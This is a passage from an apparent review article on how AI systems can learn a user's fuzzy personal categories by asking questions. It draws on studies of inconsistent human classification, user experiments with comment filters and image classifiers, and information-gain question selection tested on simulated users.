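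Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. A user with an unusual idea of promotional email therefore probably won't think to mention it in the first message, and the assistant will find out only by asking or making a mistake.

### The handwriting experiment

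In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum asked people to classify invented images of handwritten characters, using an algorithm that had already done well in tests without people. Their paper *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* reports a proof that membership questions make it possible to learn certain small neural networks in a reasonable time, a problem that is NP-hard from examples alone. The proof covers networks with up to four hidden units, the units between input and output, but in tests the method learned far more complicated functions. On some of the larger test problems, the standard training method produced networks that fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing. The membership questions in these tests were about artificial networks, so a computer could answer every one correctly.

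Lang and Baum then applied the algorithm to handwritten digits, with people answering the questions. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and the attempt failed because people answered such questions very inconsistently.

In theory, the blur was a better question than a clear 5, because only the blur splits the remaining possibilities. Binary search also asks mostly about cases near the line. In the earlier search, which placed the line between emails 612 and 613, seven of the ten questions were about emails within 20 places of it. If the user can't reliably classify emails that close to the line, the search still ends at one exact position, but the user's answers don't support that precision.

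The question that would be most informative if people made no mistakes is therefore often the one they answer least reliably. Suppose an assistant can ask about one of two emails, and it estimates a 50% chance that the user would delete the first and an 80% chance that the user would delete the second. If the user never makes a mistake, asking about the first email provides 1 bit of information and asking about the second provides 0.72. But if the user answers wrongly 40% of the time about the first email and 5% of the time about the second, the first question provides only 0.03 bits and the second 0.49, so an assistant that ignores errors would choose the less informative question.

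The conflict is weaker when the user has a firm view on a case that divides other people, as most of the students did about chess. Only the assistant is then unsure what the user thinks. However, Koriat and Sorka found a correlation of 0.81 between how many people gave an answer and how consistently individuals repeated it. An assistant that picks questions because other users disagree about them will therefore tend to pick ones that people answer less consistently.

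The blurs were also an extreme case because nobody had written them. The headphone receipt is a real message, and the user has reasons to keep it or not.

Comparison questions don't require the user to say where the line is, but they assume that a single score determines both how clearly a case belongs and whether it belongs at all. Hampton's reanalysis tests a similar assumption by comparing one group of students' typicality ratings with how often another group put each item in the category. Among the 324 intermediate items, typicality predicted the share of "yes" answers well, with a correlation of 0.85. But 36 of the 482 items were far off the prediction. People put whales in the fish category less often than their typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes in the fruit category more often. Similarly, a fraud alert that a bank has designed to look like an advert might rank high in a comparison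 even though the user would never call it promotional.

### Letting people say they are unsure

Angluin and colleagues responded to the handwriting failure with a new kind of membership question that lets the person answer "I don't know". They proved that some kinds of rule can still be learned efficiently this way. They allow the learner to classify the "I don't know" cases either way, reasoning that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the system's answer doesn't matter. This reasoning is harder to accept for email, because a user who hesitates over a receipt may still be upset to lose it.

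The proofs also assume that every definite answer is correct and that the person says "I don't know" to the same cases every time. Experiments by Hampton and colleagues suggest that people don't behave like this. In one, 32 students judged 150 statements, then judged them again a week later. Half the students could answer only true or false. The other half could also say they were unsure, and were told to choose true or false only if they were 100% certain.

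| Kind of statement | Consistency with true/false only | Consistency with an "unsure" option |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Category membership | 82% | 81% |
| Facts about the student's own life | 88% | 86% |

(Exact repetition is harder with three options than with two, so the last column measures how consistently students separated the definite answers from everything else.)

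The option to answer "unsure" helped with general knowledge, where students who were unsure the first time said so again 80% of the time. For categories, students repeated only about half of their "unsure" answers. The larger experiment, with 132 items, confirmed that the option made no difference to consistency for categories (83.6% against 83.2%). A third experiment found no benefit for statements about personal ethical beliefs and aspirations.

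Hampton and colleagues explain this with a threshold model. A person judges how similar an item is to a typical member of the category and says yes if the similarity is above a threshold. Both the judgment and the threshold vary a little at random. Adding an "unsure" option replaces one threshold with two, but each varies as much as the original did. Deciding whether an olive is *definitely* a fruit is therefore no easier than deciding whether it is a fruit.

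An "unsure" button can still be useful in an email assistant, because the user can press it to have the assistant leave a message alone. But the assistant shouldn't treat the user's other answers as more reliable just because the user could have chosen "unsure."

### Categories that change during labelling

People sometimes contradict their earlier answers because their idea of the category has changed. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, studied people who label data to train a system, for example to recognize spam. When these people change their idea of a category as they see more examples, their later labels can stop matching their earlier ones.

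Their remedy, structured labelling, lets people group related items as they work. Someone sorting mail might put charity appeals in one group, then notice that the local ones are different, move them to a separate group and change their labels all at once. Earlier decisions stay visible, so people don't have to remember them. In five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, people whose concepts were changing labelled more consistently with this method than with ordinary labelling.

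More consistent labels aren't necessarily closer to what people want. If a labeller's first decision about charity appeals was arbitrary, reminding them of it may lead them to repeat it. Still, an assistant could easily use such reminders. When it asks about a hospice's appeal, it could mention that the user deleted two earlier appeals and ask whether this one is different.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a similar effect among people who judge text written by language models. Its system, EvalGen, helps a user write automatic checks for a model's output. It suggests criteria, produces several versions of a check for each one, asks the user to grade some outputs, and keeps the versions that agree best with the grades. In a user study, people needed criteria before they could grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some criteria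 seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen, so the user could not have stated them in advance. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how common criteria drift is.

Strict elimination assumes that the concept stays fixed, which is false when criteria drift occurs. An assistant could check for drift by repeating its first question at the end, though this would interrupt the user once more.

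### Constructed preferences and noisy measurements

One broad explanation for why people contradict themselves is the threshold model, in which a person has a fairly stable concept and each answer is a noisy measurement of it. A rival explanation comes from work on preferences by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. As Koriat and Sorka summarize it, people generally construct a preference when asked, rather than retrieve a ready-made one from memory. This would explain why stated preferences vary with the task, the context and the person's goals.

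Koriat and Sorka apply this idea to categories. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with an apple, then think of a green prune, then try to remember where the supermarket keeps olives. In their model, the person draws up to seven such clues from memory and gives the answer that most of them favour, stopping early if three in a row agree. If 70% of the available clues favour "yes" and the person always draws seven, they would answer "yes" about 87% of the time and give the same answer on two occasions about 78% of the time.

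In the model, a person constructs each answer afresh from a stable pool of clues, so the answers vary at random around a fixed tendency, just as noisy measurements would. Random reversals are therefore compatible with both constructed answers and measurement noise, but changes in a consistent direction would count against pure noise.

Hampton and colleagues' figures show little overall drift. In the larger experiment, 7% of all answers changed from "yes" to "no" and 9% from "no" to "yes". The two percentages would be about this close if the changes were random, but also if some students had drifted toward "yes" and others toward "no".

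Context can shift people's answers mostly in one direction. Koriat and Sorka had 36 students judge ten borderline items, once after a neutral passage and again after one written to encourage the less common answer. The students changed their answers in the expected direction 36% of the time and in the opposite direction 4% of the time. The majority view reversed for three of the items, including whether dancing is a sport. Random error alone would not produce such a one-sided shift, but everyday contexts may well have smaller effects, because the experiment used items people already disagreed about and passages written to sway them.

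An assistant's question also provides context. A user asked "Is this promotional?" may notice the coupon on the receipt, while a user asked "Should I delete this?" may think of the warranty.

Order effects would be further evidence that the questions help to create the answers. Half of a group of users could see the charity appeal before the newsletter, and the other half could see it after. If the two halves classify the newsletter differently, seeing the appeal first has affected their answers. Researchers could also repeat the questions over several rounds. If people have a fixed concept and the noise in their answers is constant and independent, any two rounds should agree equally well. If people are working out their category as they go, later rounds should agree better with each other than with the first, though people who remember their previous answers would produce the same pattern.

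How an assistant should handle inconsistent answers depends on their cause. If the user has a stable concept and makes random errors, the assistant should combine all the answers, weighting old and new equally. If the concept is changing, it should trust recent answers more and recheck early ones before acting on them. If the answer depends on context, the assistant should phrase its questions in terms of the action it is about to take, because the user will judge the result in that context.

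### Categories that someone will act on

Most of these experiments asked students about common nouns, and their answers had no consequences. A user who wants a mailbox cleared has a purpose, which might help them draw a sharper line. Koriat and Sorka's data offer little support for this. On nine of their ten items, 24% of answers went against the majority after passages meant to sway people, compared with 31% after neutral passages and 32% with no passage. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only nine items the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The passages also described imaginary situations, whereas a user knows why their own mailbox is full.

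The data on beliefs and aspirations are closer to what an assistant asks about, because they concern what people want for themselves. An "unsure" option didn't make the definite answers more consistent there either, so the result isn't limited to classifying things like olives and bookends. But the students' answers still had no consequences. A user who will lose a receipt by answering wrongly may think longer than a student deciding whether chess is a sport, and so may answer more consistently. A user in a hurry may instead tap "delete" just to dismiss the question.

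## Experiments in which people teach their own categories to a system

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments that resemble the mailbox example more closely than the studies of olives and bookends do. A person spends 5 to 45 minutes teaching a system a category of their own, and the researchers then check how well the system sorts new cases for that person.

Four of these experiments are reported in enough detail to compare. They used two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 from 2025, and CLIP and ALIGN, two older models that match pictures with text. The newer models that exist for all of these tasks would probably follow a written description more accurately, but they are less likely to change what people leave out of their descriptions or how soon people tire of labelling.

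### Five minutes of questions

Li and colleagues tested GATE, their method in which a language model writes the questions, on 388 people in three domains. Some participants said which online articles they would like to read, some said when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and others said which strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

For five minutes, GPT-4 asked some participants either to classify edge cases it had invented, to answer yes/no questions, or to answer open questions. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead. In the article domain only, two more groups labelled real headlines. One group saw random headlines, and the other saw headlines from 15 clusters of similar articles in turn, a simple form of pool-based active learning. Each person used one method, and each method had 19 to 31 people per domain.

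Everyone then classified a set of test cases, and GPT-4 used what each person had said or written to estimate how likely they were to answer "yes" to each one. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues recalculated this score for each minute of the conversation, subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A method that gains 0.1 in the first minute and then stops improving does far better on this measure than one that gains 0.1 in the fifth minute.

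Asking people questions usually worked better than knowing nothing about them. The gain was statistically significant for all three kinds of question with articles and bread, but with email addresses it was significant only for questions about edge cases. The comparison with written descriptions was less clear. GATE did better in 6 of 10 comparisons by the final gain and in 7 of 10 by the time-weighted measure, although three methods in three domains make only nine comparisons. These counts include differences that could easily be due to chance. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in every domain, but the study was too small to establish this for bread. For articles, GATE was significantly better than both ways of labelling headlines, and open questions did particularly well.

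The yes/no questions may have done well partly because people could type any reply. One participant, asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters in an address, answered that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs weren't. That answer gives far more information than a plain yes or no, so buttons marked "yes" and "no" might not do as well.

People's written descriptions of their rules for email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no description at all. The difference may be noise, but some people also described rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. People were also too confident in their descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well their descriptions covered their preferences at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for bread. After seeing the test cases, they lowered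 these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's judgments. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers between people who had answered questions and people who had written descriptions, and saw no overall shift. However, the shares would also match if the questions had moved some people towards "yes" and equally many towards "no". Writing a description may change people's minds too, so both groups could have shifted together.

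Participants could look back at their earlier answers while they classified the test cases. Li and colleagues told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but couldn't check whether they did. Anyone who repeated their earlier answers instead would have made the system look more accurate than it was.

GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating information gain or the value of information, so a system that calculated either one might learn more about a user's category in five minutes.

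### Labels, rules and written descriptions

GATE's participants had one attempt at a description and never saw the results it produced. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, let people see the results and revise. They asked 37 people with no programming experience to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted a large number of comments. Each person marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove", then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

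People trained the first kind of filter by labelling comments, and the system repeatedly selected for labelling those whose predicted labels were least certain. They built the second by writing rules from lists of keywords, with exceptions, while the system suggested similar phrases. They created the third by describing the comments they wanted to remove, with optional examples, and GPT-4 applied the description.

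The results use three standard measures. *Precision* is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed. *Recall* is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. *F1* is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so it is low if either is low. The table gives the average differences after 15 minutes, with an asterisk on those that are statistically significant.

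| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions compared with labels | +0.07 | +0.21* | +0.14* | 0.00 |
| Descriptions compared with rules | −0.02 | +0.23* | +0.11* | 0.00 |
| Rules compared with labels | +0.10* | −0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Descriptions have the best F1, but the last column shows a drawback. People wanted to remove about 35 of the 100 test comments, so a gain of 0.21 in recall means the filter caught about seven more of them. Since it sorted no more comments correctly overall, it must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Someone who receives a lot of abuse may accept that. In the mailbox example, where wrongly deleting a receipt is a loss of 30 and wrongly keeping one is a loss of 5, the same change would add a loss of 210 and prevent a loss of 35.

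Filters built from descriptions improved quickly and then stalled. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. The other two kinds of filter kept improving slowly but had started much lower.

People rarely managed to make their descriptions more precise. They found it harder to narrow the types of unwanted comment they already had than to add new ones, so they tended to add new ones. One participant couldn't get GPT-4 to separate mild insults from serious attacks, and another couldn't get it to separate threats from other uses of the word "shoot". Many gave up on general wording and pasted in comments as examples or listed forbidden words. Even then, GPT-4 sometimes failed to remove a comment that the person had pasted in as an example of what to remove.

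The method people found easiest depended on what they had in mind. In interviews and survey answers, they preferred labelling when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't explain why they didn't want it. Descriptions suited people with a clear, general criterion, such as calls for violence. Rules suited those who wanted to avoid one topic or event, such as a particular bombing. Labelling could frustrate people with a clear criterion, because the comments they were shown might include none that met it. One participant worried, without being prompted, that if all the labelled comments happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove comments about Texas, which is the problem in the tank fable.

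The filters also used different models, so the experiment doesn't show that descriptions are better than labels in general. The filter based on descriptions used GPT-4, while the one based on labels used a much simpler statistical classifier that had to learn from the labels what the person disliked. The participants were also mostly undergraduates, and all the comments were in English and about politics.

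In a follow-up, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) gave a language model both a written description of a category and labelled examples. Sixteen people started from a vague description, such as comments that spread hate towards people because of who they are. They labelled 20 comments, at least half of which the model had classified inconsistently across repeated runs. In one condition, a program then rewrote the description to fit the labels. In the other, people picked out mistakes, explained what was wrong, and chose among suggested rewrites.

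The two versions did about equally well on new comments, with an F1 of 0.76 when people guided the changes and 0.75 when they didn't. This comparison may understate the value of guidance, because participants had labelled the test comments at the start. At least one participant changed their mind about some comments while correcting the filter, and a filter that followed such a change would have scored lower.

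### Whether other people can answer for the user

A system could spare the user by asking someone else the questions. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues tested this with pictures in *Agile Modeling* (2023). Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for one concept, ranging from "pie chart" to "gourmet tuna".

The volunteer wrote a few phrases for things inside the category, such as seared tuna, and for things that someone might mistake for members of it, such as canned tuna. The system found pictures that matched these phrases, and the volunteer marked 100 of them as in or out. The system then trained a small classifier on the answers, searched ten million pictures for those it classified with the least confidence, and asked the volunteer to rate 100 of these. After five rounds of this, the volunteer had rated 600 pictures. The whole process took 24 minutes on average, including about 17 minutes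 of rating.

Stretcu and colleagues compared the volunteers' classifiers with one given only the name of the concept. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over different levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The volunteers' classifiers scored at least 3% higher than the name-only classifier after five minutes of rating, and 16% higher after the full 24 minutes.

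The researchers then repeated the process with paid workers in place of the volunteers. The workers read the volunteer's own instructions, including notes on difficult cases, and three of them voted on each picture. A later paper, *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024), gives scores for each concept and adds a machine labeller. A language model breaks the concept into simple questions about a picture, such as whether it contains tuna. An image model answers them, and the language model decides whether the picture belongs. The user labels only 100 pictures, which the system uses to choose among six versions of this procedure. Toubal and colleagues used PaLM 2 and PaLI-X, Google models from 2023.

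| Concepts | User, 600 labels | Crowd, 600 | Crowd, 3,000 | Machine, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven easier concepts | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average of seven harder concepts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Healthy dish (harder) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Stop sign (harder) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Hand pointing (harder) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

For the easier concepts, five times as many labels from the crowd made up for the user's absence. For the harder concepts, the extra labels didn't help, and the average fell. More labels should have helped if the workers had only made random mistakes, which suggests that they were labelling a somewhat different concept. The user who defined "stop sign", for example, had a self-driving car in mind and counted only real signs in traffic, not posters, drawings or stickers.

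The machine appears to match the user on the harder concepts only because of "hand pointing". Without it, the user's average is 0.61 and the machine's is 0.56. The machine also saved less effort than Toubal and colleagues claim. They say it reduces the user's work from about 2,000 labels to 100, but the volunteers in the earlier study gave 600 training labels, and Toubal and colleagues' own comparison uses about 600.

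These figures are only indirect evidence of how far the crowd's concept differed from the user's, because they measure the classifiers rather than the labels. Concepts were also classed as "harder" solely because CLIP did badly with their names, so the group includes "astronaut" and "block tower", which depend little on taste. Each concept had only one user, so the results can't show how unusual that user's idea of a healthy dish was.

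### Showing people cases they had not considered

The volunteers in *Agile Modeling* could start labelling at once only if they already knew roughly what they wanted. Leijie Wang, the lead author of the comment-filter study, then worked with Stretcu and others on a system for people who don't, described in *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025). They modelled it on professional content moderators, whose drafts show that they first sketch a category and then look for pictures that expose problems with it. In interviews, moderators said that finding those pictures was the slow part. Searching for similar pictures returned ones that looked alike but weren't borderline.

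In the first stage, which Wang, Stretcu and colleagues call scoping, a language model splits the category into smaller ones and shows a few pictures of each. For "healthy food", these might be smoothies, raw ingredients, and people shopping for groceries. The user marks each group as inside the category, outside it, or irrelevant. The user is answering yes/no questions about features, and the pictures make it clearer what each answer covers.

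In the second stage, the system asks membership questions about borderline pictures. It finds and uses them as follows.

1. A language model reads the current definition and writes searches for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise or sweet fruit juice. Each search brings back 50 to 100 pictures.
2. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by what they have in common visually.
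3. It chooses one group to show, preferring groups that have exposed mistakes or drawn useful comments before, but also trying groups it has rarely shown.
4. A model writes one sentence on why each picture in a sample from that group is doubtful. The system selects at least six pictures with similar sentences, so that the whole batch concerns a single ambiguity, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy meal can have.
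5. The user marks each picture as in or out and, where the current classifier disagrees, can briefly say why.
6. A language model writes several new versions of the definition. The system keeps the one that best fits all the user's answers so far, and the user can edit it.

In step 3, the system calculates a score for each group *m* and shows the group with the highest:

score(*m*) = *μ̂*(*m*) + *β* √(log *t* / *n*(*m*))

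Here *μ̂*(*m*) is the group's average usefulness so far, *n*(*m*) is the number of times the user has seen it, *t* is the round number, and *β* sets how much to favour groups the user has seen less. Suppose *β* is 1 in round five. A group with an average usefulness of 0.6 over three showings scores about 1.33, and one with an average of 0.3 from one showing scores about 1.57. The system shows the second group, in case its first batch was unrepresentative.

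Selecting pictures by the reason for doubt differs from the method in *Agile Modeling*, where the system asked about the pictures its classifier labeled with the least confidence. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues avoided that method because a model that follows a written definition can have high confidence about a picture that people find doubtful, and low confidence about one they find obvious. Selecting by the reason for doubt also gives the user several related pictures to compare, whereas each picture in a list of uncertain ones may raise a different problem.

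Nine people with no professional moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions. In one session they used the system. In the other, which the researchers call manual deliberation, they searched for difficult pictures and edited the definition themselves, and could consult an automatically written one. Each participant worked on healthy food in one session and "paid to play" in the other, a moderation category for clickbait pictures that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of work on the definition, the participant labelled 200 test pictures.

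The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average F1 scores when classifying with each of three definitions: the short one participants started from, one a language model had expanded without their help, and the participants' final version.

| Concept and method | Short definition | Expanded automatically | Participant's final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
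| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The two groups differed before anyone had improved the short definition of healthy food, which scored 0.48 in the system group and 0.82 in the manual group. The final scores in the last two rows, 0.58 and 0.79, therefore don't show that the system made things worse. The model and the pictures were the same, so the gap must come from the labels. Only the people in the manual group happened to have an idea of healthy food close to Gemini's.

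The researchers could have avoided this by having each person use both methods on the same concept, but people who had decided what healthy food meant in the first session would have carried that decision into the second. They instead compared gains over the short definition. With the system, F1 rose by 0.11 for "paid to play" and 0.10 for healthy food. With manual work, it rose by 0.08 for "paid to play" and fell by 0.03 for healthy food. The comparison is still unfair for healthy food, because a group that starts at 0.82 has less room to improve. Each average also comes from only about four or five people.

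Participants labelled the test pictures after the deliberation, so their labels reflect the view each person ended up with, which is probably the one they want the classifier to follow. But someone who has just decided that creamy salads don't count will label the pictures accordingly, even if they would have counted them an hour earlier. The short and automatically expanded definitions didn't include these decisions, so every change of mind during the session counted against them. The two comment-filter experiments had the opposite bias, because people labelled the test comments first.

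The researchers also gave the finished definitions to two versions of Qwen3-VL, a different image model. For "paid to play", the manual definitions now improved F1 more than the system's, by 0.15 and 0.12 compared with 0.06 and 0.10. The system had chosen its definitions by how well they worked with Gemini, so part of its original advantage may have been specific to that model. For healthy food, the system's definitions still raised F1 by 0.05 on both versions, while the manual ones made no difference on one and lowered it by 0.05 on the other.

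The system's clearest benefit may be that people considered a wider range of cases. Participants working manually tried about seven searches each and often stayed with one kind of difficulty, such as healthy food served with fried food. One said it was hard to search for pictures that contradicted a definition without knowing where its borderline was. People using the system also had to decide about dishes still in preparation and pictures where food wasn't the main subject. The experiment didn't test the parts of the system separately, though, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the pictures and how much from the automatic rewriting.

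### How tiring people found each method

All of these methods take effort from the user, and in several of the experiments participants reported how much. In the GATE study, participants rated how mentally demanding their task was from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to classify a case or answer a yes/no question. Similarly, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues found that people rated labelling comments as significantly less demanding and less frustrating than writing either rules or descriptions.

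Labelling can be the heavier burden despite these ratings. The volunteers in *Agile Modeling* took a median of 1.7 seconds to rate a picture, but rating 600 pictures took them 17 minutes. In the comment experiment, people read 133 comments on average when they labelled and 53 when they wrote descriptions, a difference that matters if the comments are abusive. One participant with a clear criterion complained about having to make dozens of small decisions to convey something they could have said directly.

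Choosing the cases for people also reduces their effort. In the *Agile Deliberation* experiment, participants rated the effort needed to get good performance at 3.11 with the system and 4.67 when working manually, and they reported less stress with the system. Each person rated both methods, so their ratings are easier to compare than the F1 scores, although the two sessions were about different concepts. They also rated mental demand lower with the system (3.22 versus 4.56), but with nine people that difference wasn't statistically significant.

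However, all 16 participants in the *Promptimizer* experiment preferred guiding the filter's changes to letting the program make them, even though they found it fairly demanding and it made no measurable difference to accuracy. They liked being able to decide which mistakes mattered. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang then gave a tool with the same method to ten YouTube creators for three weeks, and six were still using it afterwards or said they would like to. But creators have a strong interest in their comments, and someone who wants a mailbox cleared quickly may not enjoy the control as much.

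### Examples against words

In the four main experiments, a category's name was a poor guide to what a particular person meant by it, and a few minutes of that person's input usually helped. People's first descriptions were also incomplete. GATE's participants thought less of their own descriptions after seeing test cases, and the comment filters stopped improving while people still had distinctions they couldn't put into words. The volunteers who labelled pictures began with phrases, then needed hundreds of examples to get much better results than the phrases gave.

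In the GATE study, questions often did better than written descriptions, whereas in the comment experiment, written descriptions did better than labels. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. The GATE study also tested labelling with existing articles, and open questions clearly did better. In both studies, then, people with broad preferences conveyed more in a few minutes by using words than by labelling examples, since a single statement, such as that they avoid politics, can classify thousands of articles.

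Examples worked better where people couldn't state their rule. Few people have thought about what makes an email address look valid, and only the edge cases gave a significant gain there. The comment experiment suggests the same, since people who couldn't describe their rule any further started pasting in comments.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives another reason not to rely only on what users say. In the experiment, 50 people each made 15 choices between two emails, picking the one they would rather have an AI draft. They also ranked four features of the emails by importance. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write and hardly at all on its urgency, and their rankings did not reliably predict these choices.

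People's answers about specific cases don't always show what they want either, because people can misjudge a case or change their minds as they go. The participant who insisted on .com or .co.uk but accepted a .edu address may have forgotten universities when stating the rule, or may have accepted the address by mistake. A system that silently follows either the rule or the example will be wrong for some users, so it could point out the conflict and ask whether other endings are acceptable too.

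## Tests of language models on simulated users

In the GATE study, GPT-4 wrote its questions without calculating how much it would learn from the answers. Testing whether such a calculation helps takes thousands of conversations under the same conditions, which would be slow and expensive with people. Researchers often use a *simulated user*, a program that answers in a person's place. It is usually a second language model with a profile or target that the first model can't see. Some of these tests measure how well a model chooses its questions, and others measure whether it asks when it should. Few involve a category with an unclear edge, so the results apply only indirectly to a task like clearing a mailbox.

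### Choosing questions by information gain

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model supplies guesses and questions, and a program chooses which question to ask each turn.

1. The model lists a varied set of things the user might want, given the answers so far.
2. For each of these hypotheses, the model estimates how likely the user's earlier answers would be if it were true. The program drops any hypothesis that gives one of those answers a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.
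3. The model proposes several questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
4. The program estimates the information gain of each question.
5. It asks the question with the highest information gain, records the answer and returns to step 1, keeping the hypotheses that still fit.

For a question *x* and hypotheses θ₁ to θ_N, the estimate in step 4 is

IG(*x*) = H[*p̂*(*y*)] − (1/*N*) Σ_n H[*p*(*y* | θ_n, *x*)]

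Here *p*(*y* | θ_n, *x*) is the probability of answer *y* if hypothesis θ_n is true, and *p̂*(*y*) is the average of these probabilities over all the hypotheses. H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain after learning what the user wants.

Suppose four readings of "promotional" remain: mail whose main purpose is to sell (A), mail with any discount or offer (B), mail that tries to win customers or supporters (C), and mail with any offer or request for money (D). Suppose also that a user answers in line with their reading 95% of the time. Columns A to D give the chance of a "yes" under each reading.

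| Question | A | B | C | D | First term | Second term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I delete the charity appeal? | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Should I delete a colleague's request to chip in for a leaving present? | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Should I delete the paid newsletter? | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Do you read your email before breakfast? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

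The program asks about the charity appeal, and the user says to delete it. Under readings A and B, that answer had only a 5% chance, so the program drops them. On the next turn, the model tries to add new readings that also fit the answer.

The second term separates the breakfast question from the one about the charity appeal. Their answers are equally uncertain, but the answer about breakfast reveals nothing about what the user means by "promotional". The two questions would tie on the first term alone. According to Choudhury and colleagues, most earlier methods for language models in effect used only that term. The second term also lowers the score of a question that people answer inconsistently, such as one about a blurry figure that could be a 5 or a 7, but only if the model can predict the inconsistency.

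Step 2 is necessary because models often list hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that a mystery person was male and associated with civil rights. But, as with strict elimination, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right hypothesis.

### Results on guessing games and film tastes

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, a game in which a player asks up to 20 yes/no questions to identify something. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, and the model asking the questions didn't have the lists. The table averages the success rates of six models from 2024 over the three sets.

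| How the system chose its questions | Games won |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a question directly | 30% |
| The model reasoned first, then wrote a question | 40% |
| The model picked from a list of proposed questions by its own judgment | 39% |
| The program picked the question that split the hypotheses most evenly | 55% |
| The program picked the question with the most uncertain answer | 58% |
| The program used information gain, but without the filter | 27% |
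| The program used information gain with the filter | 71% |

GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals, from 45% to 86% on celebrities and from 34% to 64% on things. Filtering out hypotheses that didn't fit the user's answers mattered at least as much as calculating information gain, which did slightly worse than plain prompting when used without the filter.

The calculation also takes time. For one of the models, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours with the full method and 26 minutes with plain prompting. Newer models may ask better questions with plain prompting, which would reduce the full method's advantage.

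In a second test, the system had to learn a person's taste in films. Choudhury and colleagues had a model write a paragraph describing the taste of each of 200 real people, based on their ratings. Another model played that person and answered five multiple-choice questions from the questioner, which then recommended ten films for the simulated user to score from 1 to 5. The full method earned higher scores than plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Plain prompting came closer to the full method here than in 20 Questions, and choosing the question with the most uncertain answer was no better than plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking for someone's favourite ice cream, where the answer is hard to predict but doesn't reveal their taste in films.

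A taste in films is a kind of category, but a system can recommend ten films without finding the category's boundary. If the profile describes someone who loves slow historical dramas, ten obvious examples will score well, and the system never has to classify a fast one. The test also fixed the number of questions, so it didn't measure whether the system could detect when to stop asking, as the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues must.

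### Training a model to ask

A developer can also train a model to ask better questions instead of calculating information gain at every turn. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) describes and extends an earlier method of this kind, STaR-GATE. Both methods use three models. The questioner receives only the user's request, such as one for a pasta recipe. The role-player also receives a profile of the user, who may be vegetarian, and answers the questioner's questions. GPT-4 receives both the request and the profile and writes an ideal response, in this case a vegetarian recipe.

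The training program scores a conversation *s* about a task *t* by

log *p*(*o* | *t*, *s*)

where *o* is the ideal response and *p* is the probability that the untrained questioner would write it after reading the conversation. A conversation that reveals the user is vegetarian makes a vegetarian recipe more probable, so it scores higher than one about the size of the user's kitchen. STaR-GATE trains the questioner to imitate the conversations with the highest scores. Dou and Liu argue that this doesn't discourage irrelevant questions, so TO-GATE also uses the lowest-scoring of ten conversations about each task. It trains the model to make conversations like the best one more likely and conversations like the worst one less likely.

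GPT-4 then compared each trained model's final responses with the untrained model's. Because GPT-4 tended to choose whichever response came first, Dou and Liu ran every comparison in both orders.

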